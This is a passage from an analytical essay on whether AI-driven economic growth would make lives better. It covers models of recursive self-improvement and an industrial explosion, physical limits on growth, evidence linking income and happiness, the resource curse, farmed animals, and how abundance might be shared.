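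At present, an economy can use its output to build more machines, but it can't manufacture the people needed to operate them. If AI and robots could do all the work, labour could be manufactured too. The economy could then invest its output in more AI and robots, which would produce more output to invest in still more of them.

Research has a feedback loop of its own. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

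dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = L^λ / A^β

If β is positive, every advance slows the next one unless the number of researchers rises. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses λ = 1 and β = 3 in its model of the US economy. With those values, a fixed number of researchers who now improve technology by 1% a year would take about 230 years to double its level and about 33,000 years to raise it tenfold.

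Now suppose that AI does the research, and that better technology raises the effective number of researchers in proportion to A^s. The growth rate then varies as A^(λs−β), which leaves three possibilities:

- If λs is greater than β, growth speeds up as technology improves.
- If λs equals β, growth stays exponential.
- If λs is less than β, growth fades.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow. Even if machines do all the research, each improvement may be so much harder than the last that progress slows.

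The condition applies only to growth from new ideas. An economy that builds its own workers can keep growing exponentially with existing technology for as long as raw materials and energy last, and any new ideas make it grow faster. The case for an "industrial explosion" is based on this possibility.

### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, then AI-run robots replace them, and eventually extremely small machines may replace the robots.

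For the first stage, they estimate a tenfold rise in physical output within a few years. They suppose that AI guidance could double what a typical manual worker produces, that better management could triple what firms get from their workers and equipment, and that displaced office workers could double the manual workforce. Together these gains multiply output by twelve, which they round down to ten. They base the first two figures on the gap between average and top workers and firms. It is a big assumption that AI instructions could close that gap everywhere, since some of it comes from better equipment and local conditions.

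In the second stage, robots build factories that build more robots, and their number doubles about once a year. One supporting estimate starts from the annual output of US manufacturers, which is about half the value of their buildings and equipment. At that rate, a manufacturing sector that made only copies of itself would take about two years to double. The researchers think AI management could shorten this to a year or less.

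The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger structures. Small things can generally copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days, so the researchers treat days or weeks as a limit on how short the doubling time could become. This is much weaker evidence than the factory data. Fruit flies show that matter can reproduce quickly, but they depend on an ecosystem for food and can't build infrastructure such as power stations.

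Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed case for the second stage. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Binder adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and replaces human labour with robots and computer chips. He then uses a method developed by John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which this economy could reproduce itself, and finds that its output could double roughly every year without any new science.

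The economy could grow this fast because it could reinvest far more. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would be of little use without people to staff them. But a robot that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks.

The result holds under fairly harsh changes to the assumptions. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which gives the full calculation, Binder assumes that robots are ten times as expensive and that replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing power. The economy still doubles in just over two years. If instead its owners reinvest only half of the output, it doubles every 20 months. Growing fourfold would use up most of the remaining oil, and switching to solar or nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two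 years than one. But in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he estimates that better production methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

These growth rates apply to an economy that machines already run and that concentrates on making more machines. Today's economy would need several years to get there. Binder expects electricity generation, for example, to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Robot production also starts from a low base. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. That number was doubling every six months, but in the far more mature robotic arm industry, production was doubling only every eight years.

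Readers of Binder's calculation have questioned whether chip production could expand so quickly, since the most advanced chips depend on complex machines with long delivery times. He replies that chips make up a small share of the capital the economy would need, so it could afford to spend much more on them. He also concedes that his tables might hide a chip bottleneck inside a broader industry. More spending doesn't always speed up production when only a few firms know how to make something. An input-output table also records what industries bought from one another in a normal year, not how fast they could expand in an emergency.

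### The slowest tasks

Many economists expect much less from AI because they think growth depends on the tasks that machines can't do. Desktop computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone still has to decide what to compute. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet.

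Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links". Suppose that machines can suddenly do, in unlimited quantities and for free, all the tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and that nothing else changes. In their model, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 it can't at all, and at σ = 1 or above the formula no longer applies and the gain is infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive labour accounts for perhaps a third, and making all of it free and unlimited would raise output by only about 19%.

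The result depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, free cognitive labour would more than triple output. The calculation also assumes that every remaining worker and machine stays where it was, but in a real economy some would move.

Jones and Tonetti's full model lets automation spread over time and speed up research. If machines keep improving as they have across US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the present trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth accelerates until the model gives infinite income around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, but the result means that nothing in the equations stops the acceleration. If people must always do some of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which they put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of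 tasks that people will probably do for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

The historical evidence for weak links is suggestive but shaky. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing machines went on improving, the US would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then. But they got their figures for how many tasks businesses had automated from ChatGPT's research tool. When they halve those figures, the estimated gap between machines' and workers' annual rates of improvement at their tasks shrinks from at least 3.6 percentage points to at least 0.1.

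The first of Binder's two replies is that workers can move. If humans must still do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 can help with it, so production could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of only about 3.6-fold when unlimited automation covers 95% of the economy, because it assumes that displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks. Binder's figure holds even if no task can substitute for another, but it requires accountants and drivers to be good at whatever work is left. They might be able to carry bricks, but not necessarily to rewire an old building or look after a dementia patient.

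His other reply is that many weak links don't affect physical production. A shortage of babysitters, for example, doesn't stop robots from making steel. This seems right, and it means the two sides are partly measuring different things. GDP covers everything people pay for, including care and teaching, while Binder counts only how much the economy can physically make. Step 2 requires only physical output. The services that machines can't provide matter more at step 3, which is about whether greater wealth makes lives better.

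The two sides are closer on the main point than their forecasts suggest. Binder writes that the standard prediction of slow growth amounts to a prediction that full automation won't happen, and that this may be right. Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth once machines can do everything. The two sides disagree about when, if ever, machines will be able to do the last tasks. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor compares 13% growth by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario with his own expectation of at least 30%, and traces much of the difference to when automation happens. RAND, a research institute, simulated one world in which AI fully replaces workers and another in which it only assists them. Annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher in the first, assuming the AI was safe and did what people wanted.

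Weak links also give optimists a reason to worry, because the dangers of AI could arrive well before its large benefits. Jones argues that those benefits arrive only after machines have taken over nearly every slow task, whereas someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system.

### What a Dyson sphere would take

A *Dyson sphere* is a shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures all its light. Building one would complete the 44 doublings. Some forecasters expect technology on this scale very soon after AI takes over research. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, has written that a population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two.

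Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, split forecasts of AI-driven technological growth into two claims. The first, which they consider quite plausible, is that AI systems will become vastly more capable once they automate AI research. The second is that enough very capable AI workers could then build almost anything within a few years. They argue that hardly anyone has examined the second claim, because people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but much less about how difficult particular technologies are to develop.

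They suggest choosing one technology and defining it exactly, stating how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then estimating how long the job would take. They don't do this for a Dyson sphere, but just defining one shows how large the job would be. A shell at Earth's distance from the Sun would have an area of about 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. At one kilogram per square metre, it would weigh 2.8 × 10²³ kilograms, close to the mass of Mercury. Collectors nearer the Sun would need less material, and thinner ones less still, but building the sphere would probably still mean taking apart a large piece of a planet. Intelligence helps to design the machines for that, but they would still have to dig up the rock, lift it into space and turn it into working collectors.

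One objection to Denain and Ho's proposal is that economists already study how AI could affect growth. They answer that GDP is a poor guide to particular technologies, since it could rise a hundredfold without anyone having set out for another star. Armstrong and Sandberg's work on launching probes to other galaxies is closer to what they want, but it doesn't specify how capable the AI is. The only public example they know of that specifies this is Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build, which he thinks could double in a matter of weeks.

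Others object that the future is too uncertain for such engineering studies to be very informative. Denain and Ho cite Konstantin Tsiolkovsky as a counterexample. In 1903 he worked out that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. They admit that they picked successes, and nobody has counted the failures. Tsiolkovsky's case also shows that proving something is possible reveals little about when it will happen, because even with the right equation, it took decades and a world war to get a rocket into space.

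Forecasting is also difficult because nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Denain and Ho suggest starting with something weaker, such as a billion AI systems that each match the best human experts. If those could build a technology in a few years, more capable systems could too. If they couldn't, forecasters would at least know that their forecast depends on abilities beyond those of the best human experts. This approach is sensible, and until someone applies it to a Dyson sphere, forecasts that put one within a few years of superintelligence have very little support.

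### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The best current evidence on feedback concerns AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress has reached *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI capabilities would go on improving faster and faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They write the condition as a product of three quantities:

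return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and find that the effect of better algorithms is about 6.5. The middle quantity must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

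The real figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have produced a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the effect of each point seems to be growing.

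This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. They list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. An estimate below threefold would raise the threshold. If the tenfold estimate is right and all else is equal, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the 9% figure exceeds it. But research effort has probably been growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that went to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort means a lower return to research, which raises the threshold.

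Direct comparisons also show AI becoming more useful to researchers. Anthropic tested Claude against its human researchers on AI research decisions. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such figures, and more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, but the trend is hard to dismiss.

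Even if the feedback became strong enough, it might not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model training that are easy to check, and then the remaining parts hold back progress. If software already runs at half its maximum possible speed, for example, AI can at most double that. AI may also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. So weak links may limit AI research as well as the economy.

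*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model and warns that progress can be rapid even when the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, and that the feedback can become self-sustaining before any acceleration is visible. If companies learn from one another's improvements, the feedback can also become self-sustaining across the industry even if no single company has reached that point, so figures from Anthropic alone could miss it.

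Forecasters disagree widely about what comes next. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported a small survey on whether growth in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These are different questions, and either event could happen without an industrial explosion soon after.

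### Whether the growth will happen

Binder's tables are evidence about what is possible. Moorhouse interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and someone who reposted the interview on an online forum remarked that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion could happen but provide very little information about how likely it is.

Binder argues that competition will drive an industrial explosion. A state that bans the robots loses factories to its neighbours, and a country that bans them falls behind its rivals in wealth and weapons. Even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from starting, and the temptation would never go away. He concludes that regulation can delay an industrial explosion but that stopping one will be very hard.

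This argument gets stronger over long periods. If there is only a 5% chance in each decade that some country begins, the chance that at least one begins within a thousand years exceeds 99%. Local opposition to data centres led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. That is good evidence against fast growth in the next few years but hardly any evidence about the next thousand. However, the calculation assumes that the chance never falls to zero, as it would if a catastrophe ended civilisation or a stable world government kept a ban in place.

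Enormous growth also requires enough demand. One reader of Binder's calculation asked who would be buying a car every other day, and suggested that growth could not outpace people's desire for more things. Another replied that countries might grow in order to win an arms race or to remake the world to suit an ideology or religion, and that there is no limit to how expensive such projects can get. These motives make enormous growth more likely, but they should not reassure an optimist.

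AI may matter more to whether this growth happens than to when. The figure of 1,350 years assumes that growth of 2.3% can continue throughout that period. If the research workforce is human and has stopped growing, the idea equation predicts that technological progress will slow until even a tenfold improvement takes tens of thousands of years. Machines that can do research and build more of themselves remove the limit set by the number of humans. Without such machines or a growing human population, a civilisation might know that the Sun's energy is available but never collect most of it.

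### Why exponential growth must end

A civilisation that had captured all the Sun's energy and kept growing by 30% a year would need the output of the whole Milky Way 96 years later. By then, even light that left the Sun at the start would have travelled only 96 light years.

The general limit comes from geometry. After t years of expansion at speed v, a civilisation can have reached at most the volume

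V = (4/3)π(vt)³

If matter is spread evenly, the resources within reach grow with the cube of time, and their growth rate is

(dV/dt) / V = 3/t

The speed cancels out. A faster civilisation reaches more at any given moment, but its growth rate falls in exactly the same way.

| Years since expansion began | Maximum growth in reachable resources, per year | Years until the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
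| 10 | 30% | 2.6 |
| 130 | 2.3% | 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 260,000 |

Each doubling of the resources within reach requires the radius of settlement to grow by 26%, so it takes 26% as long as all the settlement before it. Because matter isn't spread evenly, growth would come in jumps as settlers reached new stars. Inside the Milky Way's flat disc, resources would grow more slowly, roughly with the square of time. Over billions of years, the expansion of space would slow growth further, until settlers could reach no new resources.

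Better technology can get more out of each unit of energy and matter, but physical limits mean that these improvements allow only a finite number of extra doublings. Landauer's bound limits how many bits a computer can erase per joule, and no process can extract more energy from matter than its mass contains.

Very fast growth can therefore last for only a tiny part of a long future. It might take a civilisation from today's economy to using the Sun's full output in a century or a millennium. After that, the civilisation's resources would grow by a fraction of a percent each year for millions of years. A population growing by 1% a year would outgrow those resources within about 300 years of setting out for the stars. With resources growing so slowly, a group could get much richer quickly only by taking resources from others.

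## Wealth and well-being in the historical record

Step 3 of the argument from abundance, that greater wealth makes lives go better, is the easiest of the five to check against history. Many countries have become several times richer within a lifetime, and a few got rich suddenly by finding oil. None has come near the trillionfold rise that the Sun's output would allow, so the record covers only the first few doublings.

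### Keynes's forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), published early in the Great Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes estimated that between 2000 BC and AD 1700 no period had been more than twice as prosperous as another. Living standards in Europe and the United States, he estimated, had since risen about fourfold. He predicted that in a hundred years living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high.

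Keynes was right about income. American income per person has long grown at about 2% a year, a rate that multiplies it by 6.7 over the 96 years from 1930 to 2026. He also expected humanity to solve, or nearly solve, the "economic problem" of subsistence within the century, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population. The world then fought its largest war and its population roughly quadrupled, but incomes still rose as he had predicted.

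Keynes's forecast about leisure failed. He thought people would need some work to be content, but that three hours a day would satisfy most of them, so a fifteen-hour week might be enough for a long time. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s. Full-time employees in rich countries still commonly work 35 to 40 hours a week.

On average, people could have afforded the extra leisure. Suppose someone works 37 hours a week and earns 6.7 times as much as a similar worker did in 1930. At the same hourly wage, a 15-hour week would still bring in 2.7 times the 1930 income.

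One explanation is distribution. Project Syndicate argues that the well-off seized most of the productivity gains after working hours stopped falling, and a worker whose pay has barely risen can't trade a raise for free time. Distribution can't be the full explanation, because many highly paid lawyers and managers could afford a fifteen-hour week but choose to work very long hours.

Keynes offered another explanation. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He thought people would soon meet their absolute needs, but he admitted that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general level of wealth. If people work to afford a house in the best part of town, they have to keep working however much the economy grows, because only so many houses fit there.

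Other explanations are more compatible with step 3. People may have wanted things that didn't exist in 1930, such as antibiotics and cheap air travel, more than they wanted shorter working weeks. They have also taken some of their leisure as longer schooling, paid holidays and decades of retirement. If so, wealth did improve lives, and Keynes misjudged what people would buy with it. All these explanations are probably partly true, but more wealth doesn't fix unequal distribution by itself, and it can't satisfy everyone's relative needs.

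Keynes feared a general "nervous breakdown" once people had leisure and lost the purpose for which evolution had shaped them, and he found the idle rich of his day a depressing example. He still thought that people would learn to use their wealth better than the rich did. Brundage's society of leisure relies on the same hope. The fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted never came, so nobody has tested that hope on a whole population.

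### Longer lives and less poverty

The best evidence for optimism comes from health. The United Nations estimates that global life expectancy was about 73 years in 2024, more than twice what it was in 1900. In 1990, more than 90 of every 1,000 children died before age five; by 2023, the figure was 37. The share of the world's population living in extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices, fell from over 40% in 1990 to about 10% in 2025.

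These gains are enormous under almost any theory of flourishing. Surveys of how people feel miss most of them because they include only the living.

Rising incomes were not the only cause of the fall in child mortality. Children in the poorest countries today are more likely to reach age five than American children were in 1900, although the United States was then much richer than those countries are now. Vaccines, antibiotics and better sanitation account for much of the difference. This history supports optimism about AI among people who expect it to speed up medical research.

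But gains of this kind are limited. If 37 children in 1,000 now die young, further progress can save at most those 37. Medicine might extend lifespans much further by slowing ageing, but once everyone is healthy and well fed, extra wealth can only improve lives in other ways.

### Income and happiness

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people within a country said they were happier than poorer people did, but that average happiness in the United States had not risen since the 1940s, even though incomes had. Perhaps people judge their incomes against other people's, so nobody feels better off when everyone gets richer.

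The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008 with data from many more countries. People in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income about as steeply between countries as within them. Whole countries wouldn't differ in this way if satisfaction depended only on how people's incomes compared with their neighbours'. Stevenson and Wolfers accepted that the United States had got richer without getting happier, but regarded it as an exception.

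*Economic development and emotional well-being*, a 2026 study of 33 European countries, found that life satisfaction and everyday emotions both tended to improve as a country's GDP rose, though it doesn't claim that growth caused the improvement. In *Income and Well-Being*, Yu and Chen (2016) concluded from data on 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties that higher absolute income reduced negative emotions, but that only higher income relative to other people's increased positive ones. If that is true elsewhere, growth could greatly reduce negative emotions without increasing positive ones much.

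Researchers also disagreed about whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans, which asked yes-or-no questions about feelings on the previous day. Happiness rose with income and levelled off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found instead that average happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income well beyond $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale.

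Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed the phone data in *Income and emotional well-being*, with Mellers as facilitator. They measured how steeply happiness rose with log income at different points in the happiness distribution.

| Point in the happiness distribution | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
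| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Happiness plateaus at high incomes only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. "Income and emotional well-being: A conflict resolved" suggests that the miseries left at high incomes, such as bereavement and depression, may be ones that money doesn't relieve. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rises faster above $100,000 than below it. Kahneman and Deaton missed this because most well-off people gave the happiest possible answers to the Gallup questions, so the survey could identify unhappy people but couldn't distinguish degrees of happiness.

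The effect of income is small throughout. Median happiness at a household income of $250,000 is only about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, than at $15,000. In the Gallup data, a roughly fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as a weekend and less than a third as much as a headache. Killingsworth and colleagues also stress that they compared different people at different incomes and didn't follow people as they got richer. The link between income and happiness may exist simply because cheerful people earn more.

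### What a logarithmic relation implies

If happiness H rises with the logarithm of income Y, then

H = a + b ln Y

where a and b are constants. Each doubling of income adds the same amount, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 helps as much as going from $200,000 to $400,000. An extra dollar adds b/Y, which means that it does ten times as much for someone with a tenth of the income.

Going from an income of $15,000 to $250,000 takes about four doublings, so a five-point difference is roughly 1.2 points per doubling. Reaching the Sun's full output would take 44 doublings. If everyone's income rose in proportion, everyone's happiness would rise by about 54 points under the formula. But the median person in Killingsworth's data already scores above 50, so their score would exceed the scale's maximum of 100.

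The relation must therefore stop holding at some point, and surveys of present-day Americans can't show where. Someone with $250,000 can buy better housing and medical care than someone with $15,000. Nobody has seen what a person would do with a trillion times as much, and that person would still have 24 hours in a day and one brain to enjoy it with. A civilisation might learn to redesign brains or build digital minds that feel far more pleasure, or it might use the resources to support more people. Either could make the future much better, but the research on income and happiness is not evidence that it would.

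Even if the formula held at every income, the distribution of growth would matter more than its size. Suppose an economy grows a millionfold, which is about 20 doublings, and all the gains go to 1% of the population. Their happiness would rise by about 25 points, but average happiness would rise by only a quarter of a point. Doubling everyone's income would raise the average by 1.2 points, about five times as much.

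### Countries rich in oil and minerals

Oil and diamonds have brought some countries a great deal of income that didn't depend on most of their people's work. On average, countries with abundant natural resources have grown more slowly than others, a pattern economists call the *resource curse*. But Norway and Botswana are rich in resources and have done very well. In *Institutions and the resource curse* (2002; published in the *Economic Journal* in 2006), Mehlum, Moene and Torvik attribute the difference to the quality of institutions.

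In their model, N entrepreneurs each choose between producing goods and grabbing part of the country's resource income R, for instance through corruption. A grabber receives sR/N. A producer receives λsR/N, plus a profit π from production. Here λ measures how well institutions protect producers: at 0 the grabbers take all the resource income, and at 1 everyone gets an equal share. The factor s makes the shares add up to R. An entrepreneur gains by switching to grabbing whenever

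(1 − λ)sR/N > π

More resource income makes grabbing more attractive, and better institutions make it less so. Once some entrepreneurs have turned to grabbing, further resources make the country poorer, because it loses more production than it gains in resource income. Each entrepreneur who stops producing reduces demand for what the others make, so their profits fall and more of them switch to grabbing.

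Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They scored institutions from 0 to 1 on such things as corruption, the rule of law and the risk that the government would seize property. Their estimate was

effect on annual growth = (−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality) × change in resource share

where the resource share is primary exports as a fraction of national income. For a country with a score of 0.5, a share 10 percentage points higher goes with growth about 0.66 percentage points lower each year. After 25 years that leaves the country about 15% poorer than it would have been. The curse disappears at a score of 0.93, which only 15 of the 87 countries reached. The estimate describes a correlation over one period, but it does fit the cases of Norway and Botswana.

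Human welfare has varied widely among resource-rich countries too. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small entourage kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states when they have reason to fear a revolt.

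Resources may also change institutions. In *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), Mehlum, Moene and Torvik describe a "double resource curse" in countries where resources make bad institutions worse. Many political scientists believed that oil had a similar effect by keeping dictators in power, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no evidence of a curse in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They used data going back to 1800 and compared countries with their own pasts, which removes the effect of lasting differences in culture or geography.

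Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies captured most of the profits from oil outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of producers with more than $500 of oil income per person.

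Haber and Menaldo also observed that most resource-rich countries eventually became more democratic. Andersen and Ross reply that the rest of the world democratized much faster, and that oil's effect should be judged by comparison with other countries. Their explanation is persuasive because it accounts for both the long period with no effect and the later period with a large one.

### How far AI resembles oil

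*The Intelligence Curse* argues that advanced AI would resemble oil because it takes immense capital to build, a few companies and states would control it, and those who collect the profits wouldn't need ordinary people for revenue. Unlike oil, AI won't run out, so its owners would have less reason than an oil state to develop other industries. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) warns against treating AI and oil as the same and notes that profits from AI, unlike oil fields, can probably move between countries. A government that taxed those profits heavily might therefore lose them.

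Other differences favour the optimist. AI could raise output in almost every industry, while an oil boom can leave the rest of an economy no more productive. In the model by Mehlum and colleagues, adding entrepreneurs also reduces grabbing, because the newcomers start businesses, which raises profits and draws grabbers back into production. If AI systems can run businesses, entrepreneurial talent may no longer be scarce, though the same systems could help people to lobby and steal.

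The resources in step 1, asteroids and sunlight, are more like oil than AI is. They already exist, and people can get rich by claiming them without making anything.

The history of oil also complicates the common proposal that governments take a larger share of the profit from AI. According to *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, governments that now capture little of that profit would gain most by moving to a moderate share, which could pay for a lot of public services. But oil began to obstruct democracy when governments started capturing the profits that foreign companies had been taking. Norway has put its oil income into a fund worth over $300,000 per citizen, but it was a stable democracy with a competent civil service long before it found oil.

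### Farmed animals

The growth of human wealth has been a disaster for farmed animals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900, and puts the number of land animals slaughtered in factory farms by 2025 at over 70 billion. People now kill roughly 200 million chickens a day, or about nine per person each year. People buy more meat as they get richer, and industrial farms produce it cheaply by crowding animals together indoors.

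In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think the suffering of farmed animals may well outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being, so that the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. Chickens raised for meat typically live about six weeks, and about one is alive at any moment for each human. Their suffering alone would cancel the human gains if a week of a chicken's life is as bad as a human's weekly gain from modern prosperity is good. Someone who gives a chicken's pain a hundredth of the weight of a human's will probably conclude that the human gains are still larger, but someone who gives them equal weight may well agree with Moorhouse and MacAskill, especially after adding pigs, laying hens and fish.

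An optimist can reply that rich societies have also done the most to protect animals by law. The European Union banned barren battery cages for hens in 2012, and technology may eventually make meat without animals cheaper than ordinary meat. Wealth could then help end the factory farming it helped create. But Forethought points out that mistreated groups of people won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and building movements, which chickens can't do. Digital minds designed never to complain couldn't do so either.

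### Whether wealth improves values

Optimists can accept all these cases and still argue that wealth gradually improves societies. *Modernisation theory* holds that economic development makes people more secure and better educated, which leads them to want freedom and a say in government. Findings from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, are consistent with this theory. According to Forethought's summary, societies tend to become less traditional and more secular as they industrialise, and later to care less about survival and more about self-expression. South Korea and Taiwan grew rich under authoritarian governments and then became democracies.

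Keynes expected that once accumulating wealth no longer mattered much to society, people would see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity" and honour those who knew how to enjoy life. Incomes have risen as he predicted, but there is little sign of that change. He did say, however, that greed would remain useful for at least another hundred years.

If modernisation theory is right, success at step 3 makes steps 4 and 5 easier. But the wealth and the better institutions may have had a common cause. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states came to serve their citizens largely because they depended on their labour, taxes and military service. States that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and those that wanted willing soldiers had reason to extend political rights. Forethought considers the similar possibility that liberal values spread because societies that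 held them did better economically. Both pressures would disappear if AI did all the work. Forethought also allows that liberal values may have spread partly through historical luck, in which case their spread is weak evidence about future moral progress.

Rich democracies spend large sums on pensions for retired people, most of whom will never do paid work again. This is evidence against the view that people's treatment depends on the value of their labour. However, retired people can vote, and their societies still need their children's labour. It remains untested whether the vote would protect people if nobody's labour was needed.

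Oil states come closest to separating wealth from labour. Since 1980 they have been much slower to become democratic than other countries, which is what one would expect if much of the effect that modernisation theory attributes to wealth came from the need for labour. Yet Oman's children benefited enormously from its oil, even though their parents could not vote the sultan out. Wealth that doesn't depend on people's work can still improve their lives, but they may have to rely on a ruler's goodwill or his fear of them.

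## Institutions, control of resources and competition

Step 4 of the argument from abundance is that institutions will spread the wealth and protect it from destruction. Oman's ruler shared the country's oil money while Equatorial Guinea's kept it, so people in the two countries had very different lives even though income per person was similar. Optimists often defend step 4 by saying that once there is enough for everyone, nobody will have much reason to hoard or fight.

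### Whether plenty makes conflict pointless

Generosity could take only a tiny share of available resources. Ten billion people could each have 10,000 watts, roughly what Americans use now, from one four-trillionth of the Sun's output. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, an essay that weighs reasons for hope and gloom, similarly argues that most people would like others to live well if it requires little sacrifice, and that technology keeps reducing the sacrifice.

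Extreme poverty persists, although ending it would cost relatively little. Even if everyone now in extreme poverty had no income, giving each of them $3 a day would cost about $900 billion a year, less than 1% of world output. The fall in extreme poverty since 1990 came mostly from growth in poor countries rather than gifts from rich ones.

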